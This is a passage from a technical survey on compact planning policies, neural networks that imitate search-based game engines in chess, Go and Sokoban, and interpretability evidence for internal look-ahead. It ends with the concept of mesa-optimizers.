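The rule moves each misplaced block at most twice, once to the table and once to its final place. Every plan must move such a block at least once, so the rule never takes more than twice the minimum number of moves. Slaney and Thiebaux showed in *Linear time near-optimal planning in the blocks world* that methods of this kind can run in time proportional to the number of blocks. Their programs handled 10,000 blocks in a second, and the average plan was well below twice the minimum length.

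Finding a *shortest* plan is much harder, because step 2 leaves a choice. Suppose that a stands on b, which stands on c, and that d stands on e. The goal is one tower with a on e on b, and another with d on c. Neither of the clear blocks, a and d, can go to its final place yet, because e is not on b and c is not clear. If the agent puts a on the table, then b can go to the table, d to c, e to b and a to e, which makes five moves. If it puts d on the table first, it still has to put a on the table later and needs six moves.

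Gupta and Nau call such situations deadlocks. One well-chosen move can resolve several deadlocks at once, and they prove that finding a shortest plan is NP-hard because deadlocks can overlap in complicated ways. Their proof takes a known NP-complete problem, removing as few arrows as possible from a diagram so that no loops remain, and translates it into blocks.

If a small, fast policy took a shortest route from every start to every goal, one could also solve this problem by running the policy and counting its moves (at most two per block), and the polynomial hierarchy would collapse. So a two-line policy suffices for the blocks world if plans can be up to twice the minimum length, but presumably no policy of polynomial size always finds a shortest plan.

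### Policies for a whole domain

The blocks rule is a *general policy*, meaning that it solves every task in a domain, with any number of objects. *General Policies, Subgoal Structure, and Planning Width* (Bonet and Geffner, 2023) defines such policies by the changes of state they allow, using rules that refer to a few features computed from the state. Suppose a robot hand has to clear a block x. Two rules are enough for any number of blocks, and they use only two features: whether the hand is holding a block, and the number *n* of blocks above x. If the hand is empty and *n* is above zero, the robot should pick up a block in a way that lowers *n*. If the hand is full, it should put the block down without changing *n*.

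Bonet and Geffner connect such policies to a measure of structure called *planning width*. The measure comes from *Iterated Width*, a search method that explores states in order of their distance from the start but discards most of them. At level 1, the search keeps a state only if some fact, such as "a is on b", is true for the first time in the search. With N possible facts, it keeps at most about N states. At level 2, it also keeps a state if two facts are true together for the first time. A search at level *k* finds a shortest plan for any task of width *k* or less.

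Clearing a block has width 1, and putting one particular block on another has width 2, however many other blocks there are. The full blocks world has no fixed width unless P = NP, since a fixed width would let the search find shortest plans in polynomial time. The simple blocks rule avoids this difficulty by achieving one small subgoal after another, but its plans are longer.

This kind of structure is difficult to recognize. *Planning Width Is Hard to Approximate Even Given the Unique Optimal Plan* (2026) shows that a task's width can be hard to approximate even when its only shortest plan is known.

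### Graph networks that learn general policies

In 2022, Simon Ståhlberg, Blai Bonet and Hector Geffner trained *graph neural networks* to learn general policies from examples, so nobody had to choose the features. *Efficient Lookahead Encoding and Abstracted Width for Learning General Policies* (Aichmüller, Ståhlberg and colleagues, 2026) describes how these networks work. Each object starts with a list of zeros. In every round, for each fact in the state or the goal, a small subnetwork uses the lists of the objects involved to compute a message for each of them. The network pools each object's messages, for instance by taking the maximum, and updates the object's list. After a fixed number of rounds, it uses the lists to score the possible actions.

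The network has one subnetwork for each *kind* of fact, such as "on", so the number of weights doesn't depend on the number of objects. A network trained on 20 blocks can therefore run on 488.

This weight sharing also limits what the network can distinguish. Suppose one map shows six rooms in a ring and another shows two separate rings of three. Every room has two neighbors in both maps, so if the rooms are otherwise alike, they all receive the same messages in every round. The network therefore can't detect that each room in the second map is cut off from half of the rooms. In general, such networks can't distinguish more than a logic called C₂ can, which allows counting but only two variables per statement. Stating that rooms x, y and z all connect to one another requires three. Some networks match the power of three-variable logic, but Aichmüller and colleagues note that they need more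 data and often do worse in practice.

The number of rounds also matters. To take blocks only from the tower above x, the network has to connect the top block with x, and information travels one block per round, so a taller tower takes more rounds. With fewer rounds, the network could learn to move to the table any clear block that stands on another block. This eventually frees x, but it also dismantles other towers. *What Planning Problems Can a Relational Neural Network Solve?* (Mao et al., 2023) sorts planning problems by the size of network they call for. For some, a fixed width and depth are enough, however many objects there are. For others, the depth grows with the number of objects or the length of the plan, and in a third class the width grows too. The paper's proofs construct the networks, so they establish what size is enough, but smaller networks might also work.

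Even if the network can represent a good policy, training may not find it. In *Per-Domain Generalizing Policies*, Müller, Oster and colleagues (2026) trained networks on optimal plans for small tasks to predict the cost of reaching the goal after each possible action. For the actions in these plans, the predictions were off by only about half a step on average. Yet in the blocks world, the success rate fell below 30% once there were more than about five blocks. The plans contained only one action per state, so the network did not learn that other actions were worse and often predicted the same cost for every action. Müller and colleagues then added a penalty whenever the predicted cost of another action was less than one step above the optimum. With this change, the networks handled 54 blocks, and in seven of ten domains they reached size 100, the largest tested. With a minute per task, they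 solved 58% of the tasks from a 2023 planning competition, against 55% for LAMA, a widely used search-based planner.

Aichmüller and colleagues used larger tasks from the same competition, often with 10 to 20 times as many objects as in training. In one version, the network chose single actions. In another, a restricted form of Iterated Width search explored several steps ahead, and the network chose among the states the search found. The table gives the number of tasks solved out of 90 in each domain.

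| Domain | Network alone | Network with lookahead | LAMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks world | 76 | 90 | 57 |
| Spanner (collecting tools on a one-way path) | 90 | 90 | 30 |
| Satellite | 51 | 88 | 90 |
| Rovers | 27 | 67 | 78 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 14 | 13 | 44 |
| Floortile (painting floor tiles) | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| All ten domains (of 900) | 519 | 668 | 586 |

The blocks world result is expected, since the domain has a simple general policy. Lookahead helped most in Satellite and Rovers, which require distinctions beyond C₂, because the search handles steps for which the network would otherwise need those distinctions. Neither version of the network replaced search in Sokoban, where a single push can make a task unsolvable and deciding whether a puzzle has a solution is as hard as any problem in PSPACE.

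These scores somewhat overstate how well the networks work as reactive policies. Both versions kept a list of visited states and never returned to them, which a policy that depends only on the current state can't do. Aichmüller and colleagues also tested several trained networks per method and reported the best result. Using a small network isn't always fast, either. In one domain, about making sandwiches for children, the hardest tasks have tens of millions of possible actions, and just listing them took up to ten minutes.

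### General policies as programs

Language models can now write general policies as ordinary programs. *Improved Generalized Planning with LLMs through Strategy Refinement and Reflection* (2025) has a model read a formal description of the domain and some example tasks, summarize the domain, and write a Python program that should solve every task in it. An automatic procedure runs the program on training tasks and returns any errors for the model to correct. The programs in *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning* (2025) include reactive controllers, which take a state and pick one of the possible actions. Once the program is written, the agent can run it without the language model.

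*GenePlan* (Murray, Dervovic and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to improve such programs over many generations, keeping those that produced shorter plans. It scored plans by length, with 1 as the top score. Across eight domains, the programs averaged 0.91, compared with 0.93 for leading planners and 0.64 for a language model that reasoned through each task in text. Producing a program for a domain cost $1.82 on average, and running it took about half a second per task.

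*Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs* (2026) cites a system whose programs solved every test task in 14 domains, but points out that this doesn't show they solve *all* tasks in those domains. Any test set is finite, while a general policy has to cover infinitely many tasks. When the policy is a program, someone can at least try to prove that it always works, as Gupta and Nau did for their blocks rule.

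### Compactness from layers

The policies discussed so far are short because their domains contain many similar objects. Control problems often involve only a few continuous quantities, such as position and speed. In these problems, a network can save space by applying one layer after another.

*Model predictive control* (MPC) is run-time planning for physical systems, in which the controller replans its next N inputs at every step and applies only the first. If the system is linear, the cost is quadratic, and the limits on inputs and states are linear, the best first input is a piecewise linear function of the state. The space of states divides into regions with flat boundaries, and each region has its own linear formula for the input. *Explicit MPC* computes all these formulas in advance, which gives a table policy with one entry per region. At run time, the controller only has to find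 the region that contains the current state and apply its formula.

Each region corresponds to a set of limits that the best plan reaches. If a system has one input with an upper and a lower limit, each of the N planned values of that input can be at the upper limit, at the lower limit or in between. That allows up to 3ᴺ combinations, or 59,049 for N = 10 and 3.5 billion for N = 20. Many of these combinations never occur in a given system, but the number of regions can still grow exponentially with N.

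Networks of *ReLU* units also compute piecewise linear functions. A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. For example, a controller might push back against a displacement *x* with a force of size |*x*|, capped at 1. Its force is linear in each of three regions, and two ReLU units reproduce it exactly as 1 − ReLU(*x* + 1) + ReLU(*x* − 1).

Adding layers can multiply the number of regions. For *x* between 0 and 1, the function 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − ½) rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, so it has two linear pieces. Feeding the result into a second copy gives four pieces, and a third copy gives eight. Twenty copies give 1,048,576 pieces with 40 units. In a network with a single inner layer, each unit adds at most one bend, so the same function would need more than a million units.

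But all those pieces belong to one repeating zigzag, and depth saves space only if the control law has regularities that the layers can reuse. *Efficient Representation and Approximation of Model Predictive Control Laws via Deep Learning* (Karg and Lucia, 2020) proves that a deep ReLU network can exactly represent the MPC law for a linear system. The construction needs more layers as the number of linear pieces grows, so it doesn't guarantee that a small network is enough. In the paper's simulations, however, networks that approximated the law were more accurate than earlier approximation methods and needed much less memory.

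## How close does a trained network come to the planner it imitates?

Chess and Go are much harder planning problems than linear control, but they make it easier to check how well a network imitates a planner. Strong search programs can supply as many training examples as researchers need. Tables of perfect play exist for chess positions with few pieces, so researchers can count a network's mistakes in those positions exactly.

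### Copying Stockfish

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained networks to imitate Stockfish 16, then the strongest chess program, which chooses moves by searching through possible continuations. They extracted about 530 million different positions from 10 million games that people had played on the website Lichess. In each position, they gave Stockfish 50 milliseconds per legal move to estimate the chance of winning. The resulting dataset, ChessBench, contains 15.3 billion move values, which one processor would have needed about 24 years to compute.

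The networks were transformers, the type of network behind language models, with 9, 136 or 270 million weights. Given a position and one legal move, the network outputs a probability for each of 128 equal ranges of the winning chance, from 0% to 100%. To choose a move, the program runs the network once for each legal move, typically about 30 times, and plays the move with the highest expected winning chance, without searching through the opponent's replies. The largest network took 57 milliseconds per position on average, compared with 1.5 seconds for Stockfish.

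Ruoss and colleagues also included Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modeled on AlphaZero, in their tournament. Its *policy network* outputs a probability for every move in one forward pass, so the program can play with or without search. The table also gives results on 10,000 chess puzzles, where a solution counts only if every move is correct.

| Player | Search at run time | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
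|---|---|---|---|
| Network with 9 million weights | No | 2025 | 88.9% |
| Network with 136 million weights | No | 2259 | 94.5% |
| Network with 270 million weights | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Leela, policy network only | No | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, 400 simulations per move | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish, 50 ms per legal move (the teacher) | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |
| Stockfish, 1.5 s per position | Yes | 2935 | 100% |

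The difference between two players' Elo ratings predicts the score between them. The largest network trails its teacher by 412 points, so by the standard formula it should score about 8.5% against it, counting a draw as half a win. It trails Stockfish's normal mode by 636 points, which gives an expected score of 2.5%. The normal mode uses about the same total time but doesn't have to spend 50 milliseconds on every bad move.

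### Why memorization can't explain the results

The test positions came from games played in a different month. Of these, 14.7% also occurred in the training data, mostly because many games start with the same few moves. For the puzzles, the overlap was only 1.33%. Even if the network solved all the overlapping puzzles from memory, it must have solved more than 95% of the rest, which were not in its training data.

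The network is also too small to store its training data directly. The 15.3 billion move values would take up 13 gigabytes at 7 bits each, even without their positions. The network's weights take up about 1 gigabyte at 4 bytes each.

A network that memorizes keeps improving on its training examples while getting worse on new ones. Ruoss and colleagues saw this when they trained networks with 7 million or more weights on only 10,000 games. They didn't see it at any of the three network sizes when they trained on all 10 million games.

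In one test, a network's knowledge of the rules of chess carried over to unusual boards much better than its judgment of which moves are good. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a 270-million-weight network to output Stockfish's best move, after removing all positions with unusual sets of pieces, such as three white queens, from the training data. On boards with such extra pieces, 97% of the network's moves were legal, but it agreed with Stockfish's first choice only 30% of the time, down from 56% on ordinary positions. On artificial boards with up to 15 knights, 90% of its moves were legal and 2% matched Stockfish's.

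### What the remaining gap consists of

Choosing a different move from Stockfish's is often harmless, because several moves may be about equally good. In smaller-scale experiments by Ruoss and colleagues, a 9-million-weight network picked Stockfish's top move in about 63% of test positions, but it solved 83% of the puzzles, where a wrong move is usually a serious mistake.

Part of the gap comes from the network's input and training labels. The input is only the current board, so the network can't detect that a move would repeat a position for the third time, which makes the game a draw. The labels gave every forced checkmate a winning chance of 100%, however many moves it took. In one game, the network could have forced mate in three moves but played a move that led to mate in five. If it keeps switching between winning plans, it may never finish the game, like the replanning agent that flips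 an irrelevant feature back and forth. To avoid this, Ruoss and colleagues let Stockfish choose among the network's top five moves whenever all of them scored above 99%. The network's rating therefore partly reflects a little search in positions that are already won.

Occasional tactical blunders account for most of the rest of the gap. Strong human players who reviewed the network's games found that most of its losses to other programs each came from a single blunder. In one of these games, the network captured a pawn with its bishop and lost the bishop to a simple pawn move.

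It isn't clear that a larger network would stop blundering. Going from 9 to 136 million weights added 234 Elo points, but doubling the size again added only 40. In the smaller-scale experiments, neither giving Stockfish ten times as long for each label nor using more than 16 layers brought consistent improvement. Ruoss and colleagues concluded that perfect imitation was still out of reach and might need a different architecture. The theorems about policy size don't settle the matter, because chess is a single domain.

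### Better networks without search

A better architecture did help. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a separate input and learns which squares are relevant to each other in a given position. Monroe and colleagues trained it on games that Leela had played against itself with search, to predict how Leela's search was divided among the moves. With 191 million weights and one forward pass per move, the network reached 2374 Elo, on a scale that fixes Ruoss and colleagues' largest network at 2299, and used less than a fiftieth of that network's computation. When Monroe and colleagues instead ran it once for each legal move and chose the move with the best predicted outcome, it reached 2466 and solved 97.2% of the puzzles.

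In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) asked whether the released version of this network could improve by no longer imitating a search. They argue that a search's preferences are only a rough guide for a player that can't search, and that the training games contain positions reached by a searching player, which differ from those the network reaches on its own. They therefore had the network play against itself without search and adjusted its weights according to the estimated and actual results. In the main version, a penalty kept the network from abandoning moves that the original had rated as promising.

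After 2,000 training steps, accuracy on a new set of 100,000 puzzles rose from 93.9% to 94.9%. The original network found 99.9% of forced mates in one move, 77% in four and 58% in five. The extra training raised the figure for mates in four to 81%. Playing strength hardly changed. The best of the self-play versions gained 17 ± 8 Elo points, and Miłosz and colleagues warn that picking the best of many versions exaggerates the gain.

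Self-play mostly corrected positions where the original network had come close to choosing the right move. The right move was the original network's second choice in 71% of the positions it got wrong, and self-play corrected 29% of these second-choice positions. It corrected none of the 390 positions where the original network had given the right move a probability below 5%. A network that learns from its own games can learn only from moves it tries, and without search it almost never tried these moves.

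Miłosz and colleagues also trained a copy of the network directly on puzzle solutions. It solved 96.8% of the test puzzles, far more than any of the self-play versions, but lost 258 Elo points. In 1,000 games against the original network, it won 169, drew 101 and lost 730. They attribute these results to training on a fixed set of outside positions, which improved the network's tactics but not its play over a whole game. The 95.4% that Ruoss and colleagues reported is therefore, on its own, weak evidence of how closely their network matches Stockfish over a whole game.

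### What "grandmaster level" means

In fast games against people on Lichess, Ruoss and colleagues' largest network reached a rating of 2895, which they described as grandmaster level. Against other programs on the same site, it reached only 2299. They suggest several reasons for the gap. People often resign lost positions, so the network doesn't have to finish the game. Programs punish tactical mistakes more reliably than people do. The two groups' ratings also may not be comparable, because few people on Lichess play against programs.

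Miłosz and colleagues write "master" rather than "grandmaster" because, they point out, online ratings run well above ratings from in-person games, and none of these networks has played at the slow time controls used in serious tournaments. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) uses "grandmaster" for the same Leela network that Miłosz and colleagues started from. The paper's evidence from games with people is five wins against one player rated above 2100.

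Ratings also shift when the opponents are all programs. *CHSM8* (2026) rated Ruoss and colleagues' three networks by their results against Stockfish and got 2403, 2584 and 2505, in order of size. These ratings are 200 to 380 points higher than those from the original tournament, and the middle-sized network has the highest rating. Ratings from different tests therefore can't show how close a network is to its planner. Comparisons within one tournament are more reliable, but even there the planner makes mistakes.

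### Checking networks against perfect tables

Endgame tablebases avoid this problem. They are effectively table policies, since they store the outcome under perfect play for every position with a small number of pieces. A program computes them by starting from all checkmates and working backward. The storage grows quickly with the number of pieces. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) put the tables for seven pieces, counting both kings, at more than a hundred terabytes.

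In *On the Road to Perfection?*, Haque, Wei and Müller (2022) used such tables to test two versions of Leela's network in endings with three and four pieces. The strong version was the best of its generation, while the weak one had received only 60 training updates from a random start. They tested each with and without *Monte Carlo tree search*, the search method AlphaZero uses. Each simulation follows promising moves to a position the search hasn't examined yet, runs the network to estimate who will win from there, and uses the estimate to update the values of the moves that led to that position.

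A mistake was any move that turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. Haque and colleagues left out positions where every move leads to the same result, so a mistake was possible in every position they tested. The table gives the number of mistakes. Each side has a king in addition to the pieces listed.

| Ending | Positions | Weak network alone | Weak, 400 simulations | Strong network alone | Strong, 400 simulations |
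|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen against rook | 1,579,833 | 141,104 | 3,750 | 4,011 | 46 |
| Rook against rook | 2,429,734 | 177,263 | 6,097 | 252 | 0 |
| Pawn against pawn | 4,733,080 | 474,896 | 41,763 | 20,884 | 423 |
| Pawn against rook | 5,514,997 | 643,187 | 60,605 | 13,227 | 196 |
| All nine endings | 20,687,264 | 2,062,448 | 171,949 | 47,586 | 714 |

Over all nine endings, the strong network alone made one mistake in about 435 positions. With a search of 400 simulations it made one in about 29,000, so the search removed 98.5% of its mistakes. The weak network with search made more than three times as many mistakes overall as the strong network alone, and did slightly better than it only in queen against rook.

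In queen against rook, Haque and colleagues grouped the positions by the number of moves until checkmate and found that the strong network's error rate was higher for lengths that few positions share. Drawn positions make up 3.4% of that ending, and the network made mistakes in 2% of them, compared with about 0.15% of the won positions. The likely explanation is that such positions were rare in the network's training games, although Haque and colleagues did not count them.

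A trained network can fail in positions that look easy to a person, as well as in rare ones. Sadmine, Husna and Müller, in *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, ran a similar test on endings with three to five pieces and included the small network that Stockfish uses to evaluate positions. Without search, Leela's network made mistakes in 1.3% of won positions and Stockfish's in 1.5%. In the ending of king, queen and rook against king and pawn, a person would usually just capture the pawn if possible. Stockfish's network made few mistakes in this ending, but 87% of those mistakes came in positions where the pawn was under attack.

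These counts are also lenient because they treat any move that keeps a win as correct, even if it brings checkmate no closer. A player that makes no mistakes by this measure could still move its pieces back and forth forever without winning. In the terms used for universal plans, such a player need not be acceptance-complete.

### What search repairs and what it misses

Search improves play over whole games too. In Ruoss and colleagues' tournament, AlphaZero's rating was 1,777 Elo with its policy network alone and 2,470 with 400 simulations per move. Leela's rose from 2,292 to 2,858. Braun (2026) measured the effect over a wider range of simulation counts in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*. A network of only 6.3 million weights was rated 1,658 without search, 2,456 with 100 simulations per move, 2,925 with 1,000, 3,114 with 10,000 and 3,251 with 100,000. The first 100 simulations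 added almost 800 points, while going from 10,000 to 100,000 added 137.

Search corrects a mistake when the network evaluates later positions more accurately than the current one. In one endgame that Haque and colleagues examined, the network's first choice was a move that only draws. But it correctly rated the position after the winning move much higher, so a few simulations were enough to switch to that move. Search can also introduce a mistake. In another endgame, the network alone would have played a winning pawn move, but it slightly overrated the position after a king move that only draws. The search chose the king move for more than 2,000 simulations and settled on the pawn move only from about 2,700 onward.

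In Go, some mistakes remained even after far longer searches. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) tested KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, on endgames whose best moves an exact solver can find. On 22 difficult problems, KataGo's strong network alone found a correct move 58% of the time, and a search of 100 positions raised this to 74%. As the search grew to about 100,000 positions, the success rate first rose further and then fell. In one problem, KataGo still hadn't found the only winning move after more than 200,000 positions. It gave every move, including the winning one, less than a 40% chance of winning. Nearly all of the search went into a losing move, and more search can't correct an error that the network repeats in the positions the search visits.

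Small error rates also add up over a game. On 126 easier positions, KataGo with a search of 100 positions chose a correct move 98% of the time. Husna and Müller then had it play out games from such positions against the exact solver. Even with a search of 500 positions per move, it kept the win in only 91% of the games, since a single mistake is enough to lose.

None of these networks is guaranteed to play correctly in any particular position, and tests can easily miss their failures. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) shows this in the ending of king and rook against king, using networks whose weights were constructed directly instead of trained. One network, which followed rules of thumb, checkmated one particular perfect defender from 62% of positions, but it was sure to win against every possible defense from only 8.7%. A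 second network had the solved table built into its weights and won from every position in at most 16 moves, but its size grows with the number of positions. Checking every defense was possible because this ending has only about 175,000 positions. In full chess, researchers can measure how often a network errs on a sample of positions, but they can't rule out a blunder in a position outside the sample.

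## Do trained networks look ahead inside a single pass?

A chess network that plays a winning sacrifice may simply have learned to associate that kind of position with that kind of move. Or it may work out, between input and output, how the opponent will reply and what it can play next, which would make it a small planner. The move is the same either way, so researchers can't tell which happened from games and puzzle scores. They have to examine the network's *activations*, the numbers it computes between input and output.

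### Reading and changing activations

A *probe* is a small, usually linear model that researchers train to predict some feature from a network's activations. If a probe can predict which way an agent will push a box 20 steps from now, the activations contain that information, unless the probe has learned to compute it itself. To rule this out, researchers train the same kind of probe on the raw input, or on a copy of the network with random weights, and compare the results.

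A network may also compute something that it never uses. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) therefore adds a second condition, that changing the activations so that the probe reads a different plan must also change what the agent does. Changing activations to test their effect is called an *intervention*. Ablation sets some activations to zero, patching replaces them with activations from a different input, and steering adds a chosen pattern to them.

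### Future moves in a chess network

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied a version of Leela's policy network with 15 layers and 109 million weights. The network keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares. They used about 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a weaker one doesn't, because simple rules of thumb are least likely to work on those puzzles. In one puzzle, White gives up a knight on g6, a pawn has to take it, and White checkmates with a rook on h4.

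To test whether the network uses the rook move when it chooses the knight move, they altered the position slightly, for example by removing a piece. They picked alterations that strongly affected Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. Then they ran Leela on the original position and patched in activations from the altered one, one square at a time. In layer 10, patching the square where the player's *next* move would land had an unusually large effect. On average, it reduced the odds of the correct first move enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most sensitive of the other squares, excluding the altered square and the first move's destination, would have lowered it only to about 37%.

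One attention head, a component that passes information between squares, often carries information from the square where the later move lands to the square where the first one lands. Jenner and colleagues set this single attention weight, one of about 1.5 million, to zero. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, the effect was large enough to reduce a 50% probability of the correct move to 18% or less. Other heads connect squares that a knight, a bishop or a rook could move between, and the network seems to use them to work out what a piece could do from its future square. A probe identified the player's later move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a network with random weights.

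This is good evidence that the network represents a future move and uses it. But the evidence concerns a single line of play, in positions chosen because they call for look-ahead. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares several lines, as a search would. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one sequence of moves, but that its look-ahead varies greatly from position to position.

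Critics have objected that the network may only have learned patterns that span several moves. Such patterns would include the squares of future moves, so patching those squares would hurt its play even if the network had no general way to look ahead. One test of this objection used 1,895 composed chess problems with a single winning move. A player who has calculated a forced mate should be confident of winning and should find short mates more easily than long ones. The Leela network found the first move in just over half of the problems, but it did better on the longer mates. It estimated White's winning chances at around 40% in the mates it solved and around 30% in those it missed.

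These results make it unlikely that the network calculates most mates to the end. They are weaker evidence about whether it looks a few moves ahead in easier positions, because composed problems are unusual and a natural-looking first move is sometimes correct by luck. Pattern recognition and look-ahead are also hard to separate. The heads that follow knight or rook moves work on any square, so a pattern built from them is more general than a stored list of positions.

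Comparing several moves is another part of planning. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* examines this in a newer Leela network by approximating each layer with many simple features, such as one that is active on squares guarded by an enemy rook. For each of the network's two most probable moves, the paper identifies the 100 features that most influence the move's probability. The two sets overlapped by 7% on average, with 1.6% overlap when the network had a clear favorite and 8.4% when the two moves were close. The network therefore seems to evaluate candidate moves in parallel and largely separately. This result alone doesn't show that the network considers what would happen after each move, although the paper also reports a case of look-ahead.

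The network can also evaluate candidate moves badly. In one position, it gave 28.8% to a queen move that delivers immediate checkmate and 35.8% to a pawn capture. Ablating the feature that detects the player's own pawn on g2, which has no part in the mate, raised the queen move to 90.6%. The paper concludes that the network had given too much weight to defense. Such misses must be rare, since this network finds nearly all mate-in-one moves.

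### Solutions that the last layers override

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found a related failure in the network that Jenner and colleagues had studied. They converted the activations after each layer directly into move probabilities, which shows what the network would play if it stopped there. In many puzzles, a middle layer favored the winning move but the final output did not. Using nearly the same selection criteria as Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved.

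A correct move that appears briefly in one of 15 layers might be a coincidence, so Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier look-ahead experiments on the forgotten puzzles, with similar results. The square of the player's next move was again unusually important, and a probe could identify that move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. In 63% of the forgotten puzzles, the correct move still ranked first just before the last step of the last layer.

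The correct line involved a sacrifice in 87% of these puzzles, and in 68% the network played a quiet move instead. In 97% of cases, the network's own value estimate was higher for the position after the correct move than for the position after the move it chose.

Sandmann and colleagues attribute the failures to a learned preference for safe play that grows stronger in the late layers. When they steered the second-to-last layer to give less weight to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same steering gained 519 solutions and lost 129. With steering, the network also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so steering can create solutions as well as uncover existing ones. The 71.7% therefore doesn't directly measure how many existing solutions the preference for safe play had suppressed.

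The last layer raises the network's Elo from 1670 to 2268, so the preference isn't simply a defect. The training objective didn't require the wrong moves either. Sandmann and colleagues took the search that generates Leela's training targets and ran it on the forgotten puzzles, where it put 93% of its visits on the correct move. These positions probably never came up in training, and a habit that works well in ordinary games carried over to them.

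### Plans in networks that play Sokoban

Internal planning is easier to see in Sokoban, because a plan can be drawn on the board. The agent pushes boxes onto target squares and can't pull them back. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a network called DRC on levels with four boxes, using only rewards and no built-in world model or search. It solved 99% of new levels. DRC is *recurrent*, meaning that it reuses its layers and keeps activations from one step to the next, so it can continue a computation over several actions. It runs its three layers three times before each action.

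Guez and colleagues tested DRC for three abilities they expected a planner to have: coping with new layouts, learning from relatively little data and performing better with more time to compute. DRC had all three, but a large collection of rules of thumb might too.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, set a stricter standard, by which an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. They trained a probe to predict, for each square, whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. The predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, formed routes from boxes to targets. These routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and when a direct route turned out to be blocked, a longer one replaced it.

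Bush and colleagues tested whether the agent acts on these plans by building levels with a short and a long route. They steered the network by adding the probe's pattern for "never" on the short route and its pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long one. Steering the third layer made the agent walk the long way in 98.8% of attempts and push a box the long way in 80.6%. Random patterns of similar strength succeeded in 27.8% and 4.1% of attempts, respectively.

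Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder test on standard difficult levels. Changing the planned direction of a box changed the actual push about half the time. Many of the failures were attempts to redirect a box to where it would get stuck. When they tried every alternative direction and left out such dead ends, the success rate rose to 82.5%. The probe also correctly predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened.

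More computation improved the plans. Showing the network the first position for six extra steps, without letting it move, raised its success rate by 4.7%. The extra steps helped most in levels where an early push can ruin the solution. The network had also learned to give itself more time by walking in a circle, which it often did at the start of a level even though each step reduced its reward. Its plan improved faster during these walks than at other times. When it was given the six extra steps, about three quarters of the early circles disappeared.

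Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, then traced much of the planning process in the weights themselves. The network has 96 *channels*, each a grid with one number per square, and 59 of them store planned paths. A high number in a "right" channel means that the box or agent on that square will move right. The process works roughly as follows:

1. Some weights detect boxes, targets and the agent, and mark the first squares of possible paths.
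2. In every round of computation, other weights extend these paths, preferably straight ahead.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a path and erase it.
4. If two paths lead off the same square in different directions, each weakens the other until only the stronger is left.

In one level with two equally good routes, both were active at first, and the slightly stronger one soon eliminated the other. When the researchers removed the weights responsible for this competition, both routes stayed active. The extension weights also contain part of a world model, since they encode where each move leads. Twenty-one channels remain unexplained, but the main mechanisms also appeared in four other networks trained from different random starts.

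The planner has a limited range. In the 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the network's output stage so that it could handle larger boards, and tested it on long zigzag corridors. It solved every board up to 15 by 15 and none that were 16 by 16 or larger, however much computing time it had. In the later study, the network solved a 40-by-40 level after its path-extending weights were multiplied by 1.4. The method could therefore handle longer paths, but the trained weights couldn't keep them stable.

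### A rhyme chosen before the line

Language models generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, running a forward pass for each. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhymes. Given a first line ending in "grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the line ended in "habit" instead. When they inserted "green", the model wrote a different line ending in "green".

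The model had therefore selected a word several tokens in advance and built the line toward it. Later passes can use activations from earlier ones, so a choice made in one pass can guide the next several. This look-ahead had a causal effect, and more than one candidate was active, but it falls far short of comparing the consequences of different actions. Taufeeque and colleagues also point out that explanations of this kind hold only for the prompts studied, while an explanation based on the weights covers all inputs.

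### When does training favor internal search?

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an *optimizer* as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. Training is an optimizer, since it searches for good weights. If the trained network also runs such a search, the paper calls it a *mesa-optimizer*.

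They argue that the tradeoff between storage and run-time computation also applies inside a network. Training that favors simple solutions may produce search, especially when the situations vary a lot, because search is a compact way to describe complex behavior. But stored rules of thumb have the advantage if the network has few layers or training penalizes slow answers.

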